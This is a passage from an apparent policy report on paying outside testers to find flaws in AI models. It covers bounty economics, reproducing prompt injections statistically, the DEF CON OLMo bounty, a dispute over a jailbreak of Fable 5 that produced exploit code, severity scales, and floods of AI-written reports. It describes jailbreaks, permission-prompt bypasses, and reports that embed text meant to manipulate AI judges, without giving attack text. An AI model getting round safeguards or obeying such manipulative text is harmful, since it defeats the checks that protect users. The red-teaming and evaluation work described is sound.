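There are also few sponsors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that outside testing depends on the goodwill of a few developers, who decide whether to invite or hire evaluators. Specialists in this work therefore have few possible clients. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. That should make demand for evaluators steadier, but those placed in the companies will come from the same small pool that bounties and contests draw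 on.

### Few hunters, few entrants, few traders

A bounty with few testers produces few findings, but each tester faces less competition. In the earlier example of a $25,000 reward, a lone tester could expect to earn $2,500, compared with $1,100 for one of 20 testers. A bounty with few participants is therefore a good opportunity for testers who know how few there are, and a sponsor might attract more of them by publishing the number of active participants.

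A contest sponsor may have to pay for poor work, since a lone entrant could win the whole prize with a single attempt. But a contest doesn't need many entrants. In the earlier model, two equally skilled entrants competing for $10,000 would make 500 attempts between them, about half as many as 100 entrants would. The sponsor can protect itself by setting a minimum standard for winning or postponing the contest if too few people register.

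Markets have a worse problem, because informed traders may have nobody to trade with. Suppose a share pays $1 if someone finds a universal jailbreak, and most people think the chance is 50%. A tester who has found a serious weakness offers to buy shares at 60 cents. If only people who have tested the model bother to trade on such an obscure question, the offer is evidence of a weakness. Someone who had valued a share at 50 cents will then refuse to sell, because it is probably worth more than 60.

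When one trader's gain is the other's loss, two careful people who start from the same view of the odds cannot both expect to profit from a trade once each knows that the other wants to make it. Economists call this the no-trade argument. Recruiting more experts doesn't help, because it gives everyone more reason to be suspicious of an offer.

Real markets survive because some people trade for fun, to insure themselves against a loss, or because they overrate their own judgement. Many such people bet on sport, but few would bet on a question about one model's biology filter. The sponsor of a market on a safety question therefore usually has to provide liquidity, accepting that it will lose money to informed traders in return for what they know.

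### Is OpenAI's safety bounty short of testers?

The number of rewards paid is the sign of a thin market that outsiders can see most easily, but it is hard to interpret. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reported that OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty had paid six rewards in total, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250. OpenAI announced the public launch on 25 March 2026, so the rate was probably two or three rewards a month. The essay dated the programme to July 2025, which would mean about one every two months.

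The count of six comes only from the essay, and OpenAI's announcement contains no payment figures. Days after the launch, Quinn had found two rewards, averaging $500, on the programme's Bugcrowd page. OpenAI's minimum payment is $250, so an average of $250 means every recent reward was the minimum. If both accounts are right, OpenAI had paid only about $2,000 in total, and the recent average no longer included the first two rewards.

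OpenAI's security bounty started much faster. Fortune (2023) reported that a day after the bounty's announcement in April 2023, its page already listed 14 flaws and an average payment of $1,287.50. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the bounty had rewarded 409 flaws by March 2026, which is about 12 a month.

The essay suggests three explanations for the low number of safety rewards. OpenAI could tell them apart from its own records.

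| Explanation | What the records would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Few flaws | Many people testing for many hours, but few reports | A wider scope or larger rewards for harder targets |
| Few hunters | Few people, few reports and hardly any duplicates | Guaranteed pay, invitations and publicity |
| Strict judging | Many reports, most of them rejected | Clearer rules and published examples of decisions |

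The essay gives a scarcity of flaws as the most likely explanation. Contest results make this doubtful, since people hijacked even the most robust agents in Gray Swan's late 2025 contest. However, Gray Swan had asked developers to switch off their filters, and many successful attacks failed when it repeated them. To qualify for a reward from OpenAI, a prompt injection must work at least half the time. Flaws may therefore be common even if few qualify for a reward.

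Hunters can also earn far more for a security flaw than from the safety bounty, which pays at most $7,500, and some may not know the safety bounty exists. The essay proposes advertising it inside the chatbot, where people who find a flaw by accident would see it.

The main evidence for strict judging is the rules, which favour flaws that are easy to reproduce and fix. Some safety findings may also be missing from the count, because OpenAI's staff can move a report from one bounty to the other. Low pay and narrow rules seem likelier explanations than a lack of flaws, but outsiders can't be sure unless OpenAI publishes how many people submitted reports and its reasons for rejecting reports.

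### The launch rush and how it fades

Software bounties often start with a rush. Thomas Maillart and three colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne for *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, using rewards paid up to February 2016. Most programmes had a peak within weeks of launch, and that peak accounted for the majority of their findings. After that, the number of findings fell roughly in line with this formula:

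findings per week ∝ 1 / t^0.4

Here t is the time since launch. By the formula, a programme with 100 findings in its first week would have about 40 in its tenth and 21 in its 52nd. Some programmes did not follow this pattern. Twitter's findings came in at an almost constant rate, and those of the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

The rush fades because each person soon runs out of ideas about one product. Maillart and colleagues estimated a hunter's expected payoff from each successive flaw by multiplying the chance of getting that far by the total reward. The payoff for a tenth flaw was only about 35% of that for the first within a single programme, but about 55% higher than for the first across all programmes combined. Hunters therefore do better by moving to another programme, such as a newly launched one. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new launch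 was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at every existing programme.

These are correlations from a platform that already had a community of hunters, so a sponsor starting alone might not get the same rush. Still, they show that a sponsor shouldn't treat the first month as typical. Maillart and colleagues recommend focusing on recruiting new hunters rather than keeping successful ones, because newcomers bring different skills. In their data, doubling the number of hunters slightly more than doubled the number of flaws found.

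OpenAI's loyalty bonuses are based on the opposite idea. Both approaches can make sense for AI, because a new model gives experienced testers something new to attack. A sponsor could bring them back for each major release and recruit newcomers in between.

### Ways to attract the first testers

The most direct remedy is to pay people to look for flaws. Google has done this since January 2015, and its *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules* offer researchers $500 to $3,133.70 even if they find nothing. Any flaw they do find still earns the normal reward, and an unsuccessful search doesn't reduce their chances of another grant. Google says it introduced grants instead of simply raising its rewards because it also benefits from knowing where flaws are hard to find. Seven of the 24 bounty hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed thought pay should reflect effort as well as results.

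Google gives its grants mainly to people who have already reported flaws to it, and to invited experts. A new sponsor has no past participants, so it would have to choose people by their published work or a short trial. It should also require participants to log what they tried, which Google only requests in an optional survey. A minimum payment for valid findings, such as OpenAI's $250, is a much weaker guarantee than a grant because someone who finds nothing earns nothing.

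Inviting known experts can produce many findings quickly. After Google raised its rewards, it attracted no more newcomers than before, but a few of them were very productive. Finding such people and asking them directly may therefore work better than advertising a larger prize. Google also holds invitation-only hacking events, and its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives the results of four.

| Event in 2025 | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
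|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, on AI | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale, on cloud products | 130 | $1,600,000 | $12,300 |
| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 | $4,900 |
| Mexico City, on several products | 107 | $566,000 | $5,300 |

Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws that year, according to heise's *Google*, and nearly half of that was paid at the Tokyo event. In Mexico City, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event*, 38 hunters filed the 107 reports in three days, almost three each. Staff at an event can also answer questions on the spot, which addresses the hunters' most common complaint.

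But Google had been paying bounty hunters for 15 years and knew whom to invite. An unknown foundation might have to pay people to attend, or hold its event alongside a conference they already go to. The figures also leave out travel and staff costs, and some participants would probably have reported the same flaws anyway.

Time-limited bonuses are easier to organise. In spring 2025, OpenAI paid extra for flaws in its access controls until 30 April, according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*. In November 2026, it announced similar bonuses for newly launched features. The evidence that such bonuses work is indirect. Maillart and colleagues recommend temporary increases, and drawing attention to major software updates, because these might recreate the launch rush. They did not test this. They also suggest cutting rewards when staff have too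 many reports to handle. A new sponsor should avoid that, because an early cut would damage the reputation it is trying to build.

Free access to models and computing credits remove a cost of testing, but they don't pay testers for their time. In March 2025, OpenAI introduced small security grants, given as credits, for good research proposals (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*). Credits help students who couldn't otherwise afford thousands of queries. They are less attractive as a prize, since bug hunters ranked non-cash rewards, including hardware and subscriptions, last among the benefits of their work.

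Practice environments could bring in people who have never tested a model. The harmless trial environment proposed in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* is still only an idea, but the survey of bug hunters suggests how to design one. A typical hunter would choose a platform's collection of published reports over its teaching materials about 74% of the time. A sponsor should therefore include examples of old attacks that no longer work, showing how someone found each one, as well as exercises.

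A platform can also run a shared pool of testers for several sponsors. Levermore's report for Rethink Priorities suggests that one organisation could host several developers' models on a single connection, so testers could try a method on all of them. Gray Swan's Arena already does something similar during contests. The HackerOne data support the idea, because hunters gained by spreading their work across programmes. A new sponsor would also benefit from the platform's existing members and its record of paying them.

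A shared pool still needs members with the right skills. OpenAI's safety bounty is on Bugcrowd, which has a large community of security researchers, but the bounty paid very few rewards. For tests that need a biologist, a university department may be a better place to recruit than a hacking platform.

### What the EU code asks of a developer who finds nobody

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice allows for cases where a developer can't find a suitable evaluator. Companies can follow the voluntary code to comply with their duties under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and its lead drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

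Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to doing their own tests. The code exempts a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. It also exempts a company that fails to appoint an evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it identifies. The code's example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody has to consider the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it may still release the model.

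To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential information they need. Under the code, at least 20 business days is a suitable time for most evaluations. A call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, followed by a test of the same length, takes eight weeks, plus the time needed to choose evaluators and agree contracts. A company that starts its search a month before release is therefore too late.

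The appendix on outside evaluation requires adequate access, time and resources for evaluators, but sets no minimum fee. A company that offers poor pay is more likely to find no evaluators and therefore to qualify for the exception. A regulator assessing a failed search should ask what the company offered and why it turned applicants down. A bounty could help a company find qualified people, but it probably wouldn't replace the evaluation, because bounty hunters don't have to meet the code's standards or test the model thoroughly.

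### A launch budget of $200,000

Suppose a foundation has $200,000 to launch a bounty for universal jailbreaks, with the developer's permission and free access to the model. It invites 20 testers and divides the money like this:

| Part | Amount | What the foundation pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed pay | $60,000 | $3,000 to each tester for 30 hours of work and a log of what they tried |
| Rewards | $100,000 | $25,000 for each of the first three different jailbreaks, and $2,500 for each of the first ten partial successes |
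| Checking | $40,000 | 400 hours at $100 an hour |

As in the earlier example, each tester works for 80 hours, could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, and has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and a 30% chance of partial success. If their methods are all different, each can expect about $6,000, made up of $3,000 in guaranteed pay, $2,260 from jailbreak rewards and $750 from partial awards. That is $75 an hour, which is still less than they could earn elsewhere but close enough to attract people who enjoy the work or are better at it than average.

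The foundation could instead put the guaranteed pay into the top rewards, raising each from $25,000 to $45,000. The offer would look much more generous, but a tester's expected pay would fall to about $4,800 because the foundation would keep unclaimed rewards. About 60% of testers would earn nothing, and they would have little reason to come back or recommend the scheme to colleagues.

The checking budget has to cover a heavy workload at the start. If each tester sends five reports and each report takes three hours to reproduce and answer, checking takes 300 hours and leaves 100 for reading logs and handling appeals. If half the reports arrive in the first two weeks, the foundation needs about two full-time people then. Hiring them only after the reports arrive would cause the slow replies that bounty hunters complain about most.

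This plan would cost the foundation about $160,000 on average and at most $200,000. The foundation could use any money left over for a second round when the developer releases its next model. The budget doesn't include the organiser's time, which Rethink Priorities estimated at one to six months of full-time work for a trial bounty.

The right split between guaranteed pay and rewards depends on whom the foundation wants to attract. Experienced bounty hunters are used to working without guaranteed pay, so the foundation could move some of that money into their rewards. Biologists who have never entered a bounty have less reason to trust the scheme, so the foundation could offer them more hours of guaranteed pay and a lower top reward.

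## Confirming and grading what is submitted

When a tester sends in a finding, the sponsor has to read it, repeat the attack, check whether anyone reported it earlier, grade how much harm it could do, pay for it and deal with any complaint. All of this takes time and skill, and in 2026 several software bounties closed or paused because they did not have enough skilled people to do it.

### From receipt to payment

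The bounty for curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, received 477 reports in its first five and a half years, according to Daniel Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. About 15% described real security flaws, 19% ordinary bugs and 65% neither. Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that the team typically replied within an hour and took about 36 hours to decide that a flaw was real.

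Triage goes faster when a report contains the right details, but long forms discourage people from reporting. *FLARE-AI* compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms range from seven fields for OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The project's own form requires only six answers and shows further questions where they apply. A sponsor who gives each tester a separate account could record the model version, settings and full conversation automatically.

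Staff then try to repeat the attack and check whether someone has already reported it. In its bounty for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic pays only for the first of any duplicate reports, and only if its staff can fully reproduce the flaw. That stops people from claiming a flaw with a hasty note and working out the details later. Anthropic also pays a single bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause.

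It is rarely obvious whether two jailbreaks have the same underlying cause. One practical test is to wait until the developer has blocked the first, then try the second. If the second still works, the developer has learned something new. But if the developer's filter blocks only one exact wording, every rewording will look like a new discovery.

Planned repairs can also cause disputes. While Anthropic was working on a broad fix for bypasses of the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool, it warned that it would probably close new bypass reports as duplicates. A tester could therefore be the first to report a flaw and still not be paid for it.

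Severity usually decides the reward, so people argue about it. curl paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. Researchers normally rated the flaws they reported as much more severe than the curl team did, and the team sometimes had to overrule them. Of the 73 flaws the team confirmed in the years it paid these rewards, it rated three as high and none as critical.

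OpenAI decides safety rewards at its own discretion, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. This is quick, but it leaves a disappointed tester with few grounds for appeal. A fairer process would offer a different appeal for each kind of dispute. Someone whose attack failed to reproduce could ask for another set of trials, and someone whose report was marked as a duplicate could ask for the date and a summary of the earlier report. If the dispute is about severity, the sponsor could ask a second expert to grade the submission without seeing the first grade.

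### Confirming behaviour that comes and goes

Staff can reproduce many software flaws every time once they have the right version and settings. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the sponsor has to estimate how often an attack works.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, for example, generally requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. Suppose staff run each reported attack ten times and accept it if it works five times or more. If p is the attack's true success rate, the chance of exactly k successes is:

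chance of k successes = [10! / (k! × (10 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

Adding up the probabilities of five to ten successes gives the chance that the attack passes. An attack with a true success rate of 30% would pass about 15% of the time by luck, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail about 17% of the time. The table shows how more trials reduce these errors.

| True success rate | Passes with 10 trials | Passes with 20 trials | Passes with 40 trials |
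|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 56% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% | 93% |

An attack that works almost exactly half the time will pass or fail largely by luck, however many trials staff run. A sponsor could soften the effect by publishing the number of trials in advance and paying part of the reward for results just below the threshold.

Trials are cheap when a program can check whether the attack worked, but expensive when an expert has to read every answer. If a biologist who earns $100 an hour needs 15 minutes per answer, 10 trials cost $250 and 40 cost $1,000.

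Testers can also get around the rule by resubmitting. Someone who submits the 30% attack three times, slightly reworded each time, has a 39% chance of passing at least once. Staff should therefore combine the trials for near-identical reports.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a rare but dangerous flaw because nobody could repeat it. An attack that works 10% of the time will fail ten trials in a row about 35% of the time, and one that works 1% of the time will fail all ten about 90% of the time. A complete log from the tester's account would at least prove that the behaviour happened once.

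### The 2024 DEF CON bounty

An early attempt to pay for statistical evidence of flaws was held at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024 and targeted OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024).

Participants had to show that OLMo fell short of its published documentation. A panel that included the model's developers judged whether each problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. Every model gives some bad answers, so the panel usually wanted evidence of a pattern rather than a single example.

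The panel first checked reports quickly and sent most back at that stage, most often because they contained only an example of a known weakness. This frustrated people who were used to software bounties, where one working example earns a reward. So during the first day, the panel added $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 awards for systematic flaws. Participants then produced so many jailbreaks that by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them.

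One security engineer complained about the original rule, and complained again when the $50 awards for jailbreaks ended. The engineer still went on to demonstrate systematic flaws and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the $50 awards, and they recommend rewarding single examples, within limits.

Volunteers helped participants present their case to the panel. The software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could present only the failures. Spot checks found several reports whose claims did not match the logs. The panel also found that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than expected, so some participants had found weaknesses in the event's setup that might not have existed elsewhere.

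Harm was harder to judge than frequency because some answers were dangerous only if the user meant to misuse them, and others were illegal or taboo in one country but acceptable in another. The panel consulted legal experts and had to look up whether a chemical formula was dangerous.

McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers who can't judge reports about a particular use of a model should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse. After a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, the panel added a disclaimer to the documentation. That resolved the report, but users can still ask the model for legal advice.

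### The Fable 5 dispute

People can agree that a jailbreak works and still disagree about how serious it is. This happened with the jailbreak that led Anthropic to suspend its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. It had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners.

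Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government responded to their report with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

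This evidence supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, but the company ran the comparison itself and chose to share the report with Moussouris. The administration stressed that the jailbreak came from a highly credible partner, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). A credible source is a good reason to investigate a report quickly, but it does not show how severe the flaw is.

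The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic maintained, users lost access for almost three weeks and then got a less useful product because of a minor problem.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

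Anthropic then published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Graders score each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond their existing tools and helps even experts |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or types of attack |
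| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The total puts the jailbreak on one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise the level afterwards, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do scores zero for capability gain and goes straight to CJS-0.

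Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell then, the jailbreak would have been severe, assuming no other tool could have found the flaw. The same jailbreak would now be rated CJS-0, because every scanner can detect the flaw and attackers no longer need the model to find it.

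Comparing a jailbreak with the alternatives makes sense, but it also favours Anthropic in the Fable 5 dispute, because a jailbreak that only matched weaker models would presumably be rated CJS-0. The rule could even excuse every developer at once, because if five companies' models share a weakness, each company can argue that jailbreaking its model adds nothing to what the other four offer. Graders could avoid this by leaving models with the same weakness out of the comparison.

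The scale would also be a poor basis for setting rewards. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. A low score may be right when deciding how urgently to respond, but a bounty based on the total score would pay less for the findings that are hardest to make and penalise people for keeping them secret. A sponsor could base rewards on capability gain and breadth, and use all four axes to set the deadline for a fix.

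Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that developers would control the scale used to judge their own models. The newsletter's author would prefer that an independent body host the scale, such as OWASP, a software security organisation with its own draft scoring system for AI flaws. The author is a founding member of that project, but the objection is still a good one. The rule against lowering a level prevents later reductions, but a developer could still give low scores in the first place.

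Resilient Cyber also criticises the scale for ignoring how people use the model. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Software security has had a similar problem with CVSS, its standard severity score. US government agencies used it for years to set repair deadlines, although it does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system.

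CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks and test them on models from across the industry. Its severity scale would also consider whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or throughout a long agent task. Under this process, government testers rather than Anthropic would have made the comparison with weaker models, and the result would have been more convincing.

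### The flood of AI-written reports

Before staff can grade a report, they must check whether it describes a real problem. In 2025, the share of reports submitted to curl that its team confirmed as security flaws fell from more than 15% to less than 5%. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg mainly blamed AI-written reports, but thought reports by people had become worse too.

Three or four members of curl's seven-person team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or 30 to 240 for each real flaw if one report in 20 is valid. The worst reports were often the quickest to reject, while a long, well-written argument for a nonexistent flaw could take much longer.

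Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN. Banning them didn't work because they could open new accounts. curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

The reports then got better, but there were more of them. By April, the junk had stopped and the team was again confirming about 15% of reports (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). By late May, more than one report was arriving every day, most of them long and detailed (Stenberg, quoted in Willison, 2026). If 15% of 30 reports a month are real, the team has four or five flaws to fix each month, compared with about one in the bounty's early years. On 1 July, curl stopped accepting security reports for almost five weeks to give the team a rest (Pinggy, *curl's Summer of Bliss*, 2026).

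Ending the rewards probably discouraged people who hoped for easy money. But AI tools were also improving, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in quality was due to curl's decision.

curl seems to have been hit early. HackerOne's figures for the year before the bounty closed showed no meaningful increase in reports to comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails. Other programmes had trouble later in 2026. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, because AI was helping people report flaws faster than the recipients could assess and fix them, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).

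In March 2026, Google started requiring stronger proof for some reports to its open-source bounty, such as a reproduction in its automated testing system (CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). But on 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through that bounty because most of the growing number of automated submissions were invalid (ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions*). Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reports that reviewers had been overwhelmed. Google is still handling earlier reports and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

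Apple has kept its bounty open but limits how many unresolved reports each researcher can have. Those who reach the limit must wait 30 days but can ask for an exception, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. Apple also requires a working demonstration and can impose a 180-day pause on researchers who repeatedly send unvalidated reports.

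### The cost of checking

Suppose a sponsor receives 1,000 reports and spends $100 checking each one.

| Share of reports that are valid | Valid findings | Checking cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | $667 |
| 5% | 50 | $2,000 |
| 1% | 10 | $10,000 |

If 5% of reports are valid, checking costs more per valid report than the $1,220 that curl had paid on average for a confirmed flaw by 2024. If only 1% are valid, it costs more than the maximum reward in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty.

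Sending bad reports can still be profitable. If an AI-written report costs the sender $1 to produce and the sponsor $100 to check, and has a 1% chance of earning $500, the sender makes $4 on average.

Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, analysed this problem years before AI-written reports became common. In their model, a bounty hunter's payoff is:

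payoff = b × Φ × D − W × (t + v)

Here b is the reward for a valid report, D is the number of possible flaws the hunter finds, and Φ is the share that are real. W is the value of an hour of the hunter's time, t is the time spent searching, and v is the time spent checking the results. Checking can't make more of the flaws real, so it only uses up the hunter's time. The hunter therefore profits most by skipping it and reporting everything.

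Laszka and colleagues compare three ways to change this. In an example with two types of hunter, one better at checking than the other, they calculate the sponsor's net benefit under each policy:

| Policy | Increase in the sponsor's net benefit |
|---|---|
| Accept reports only from people with a good enough record | 31% |
| Limit how many reports each person can send | 13% |
| Deduct money from a hunter's rewards for each invalid report | 52% |

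Deductions work best because each hunter can decide how much checking is worthwhile, whereas the other policies impose the same standard on everyone. These percentages depend on assumed costs and skills, so a sponsor should not expect the same gains. The model is more useful for showing that a badly chosen limit on reports can be worse than no limit, and that none of the policies help if the reward is too low.

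### Deposits, reputation limits and AI judges

HackerOne adopted both kinds of limit and reported that the share of submissions that were invalid fell from 54% to around 25%. But these figures are from before AI made it easy to write reports. Stenberg also found that HackerOne's reputation system did little to deter newcomers, who could start again with another account. Deductions have the same weakness, because someone who has never won a reward has nothing to deduct from.

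A refundable deposit discourages newcomers from sending reports that are unlikely to be valid. In the earlier example, a $5 deposit that the sponsor keeps if the report is invalid would turn the sender's $4 average profit into a loss of about $1. Someone who was 50% sure of a flaw could still expect to make almost $250. But larger rewards need larger deposits. To deter a sender with a 1% chance of winning $25,000, the sponsor would have to charge just over $250, which many students could not afford to risk.

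Stenberg decided against charging people to submit reports to curl because international payments and refunds are a lot of work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A sponsor who keeps the deposits from rejected reports also profits from rejecting them, so it would be better to give that money to charity.

Reputation limits are more promising when organizers know who their testers are. OpenAI and Anthropic vet applicants to their biology bounties, so someone they exclude can't easily return under another name. In an open scheme, organizers could allow each newcomer one unresolved report at a time, and more after a valid one. This would delay some good reports but limit how much work one account could create.

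AI judges could do much of the first sorting. Suppose an AI judge rejects 90% of invalid reports and passes 90% of valid ones. If 50 of 1,000 reports are valid, 140 would go on to human staff, including 45 of the valid ones. At $100 per report, checking those 140 would cost $14,000 instead of $100,000 for all 1,000, or about $311 per valid finding. The other five valid reports would be lost unless their finders could appeal to a person. A sponsor could charge a refundable deposit only for appeals, so that most people would not have to pay it.

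At DEF CON in 2024, McGregor and colleagues found automatic scoring more confusing than useful. Models have improved greatly since then, and Gray Swan has used AI judges in contests with more than a million attempts. But jailbreak reports are hard for an AI to judge because they contain text written to manipulate a model. A safer method would be to have one program run the attack and an AI judge grade only the result, without seeing the tester's argument.

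The judge model's own safeguards can also interfere with grading. In the Resilient Cyber article, using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks triggered a filter, and an older model took over. A sponsor may need special access to a model without those filters, or human graders for the most sensitive answers.

### Is checking now scarcer than finding?

For open-source software, the shortage now seems to be in checking reports and fixing bugs. curl's team had more work than it could manage even after the quality of reports recovered, and larger rewards would only have added to that work. ITPro reported that in March 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security initiatives, partly to help the people who receive reports deal with AI-generated ones.

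In AI safety, it is less clear whether good testers or people to check their work are scarcer, because outsiders do not know how many reports OpenAI and Anthropic receive or reject. When a program can confirm that an agent took a forbidden action, a sponsor can check thousands of attempts with little effort, so good testers are likely to remain scarcer. When a biologist has to read the answers, checking could easily become the bottleneck, because AI can help testers produce more attempts but does not give the biologist more time to read them. The same biologists may also be among the few people qualified to do the testing.

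A sponsor who relies on experts to check reports should work out how many the experts can handle before deciding how many testers to admit. If two biologists have 40 hours a month between them and spend two and a half hours on each report, they can check 16 reports a month. A sponsor expecting many more than that would do better to pay for another biologist's time than to increase the reward.

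## Keeping evaluators independent of the company that pays them

A developer that runs its own bounty usually decides which products people may test, who may take part, which findings count, how much to pay for them and what the finders may publish. A developer that hires an evaluator under contract has much the same power.

A non-disclosure agreement lets a developer pay for a tester's silence as well as for the finding. If someone wins $50,000 for a universal jailbreak under such an agreement, the developer decides whether anyone else hears about it. That is reasonable while the developer fixes the flaw, but some agreements never expire.

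*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that evaluators may also censor themselves, avoiding findings or disclosures that could jeopardise their access to future models. Suppose an evaluation company earns $500,000 a year from one developer, and a harsh report would raise its chance of losing that work by 20 percentage points. Publishing the report would cost it $100,000 a year in expected revenue, even if the developer never made a threat. Bounty hunters have less to lose, though those in private programmes may worry about not being invited back.

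The developer can also choose a lenient evaluator. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer hires all three privately and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance of a false clearance rises to 66%.

There is little direct evidence of how often any of this happens in AI. The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in India.

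### The Gujarat experiment

In the state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

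In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
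| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Independent re-checks | No routine re-checks | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks, typically ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average fee the same.

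Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations when the plant had not chosen them. The improvement therefore cannot be due only to better auditors joining the new system.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though limiting the influence of a few extreme readings reduced that estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

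Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomised. More inspections alone seemed to do little. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives early results from a separate test in which government teams increased their visits from about two to four a year and pollution did not fall significantly.

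### Would it work for AI?

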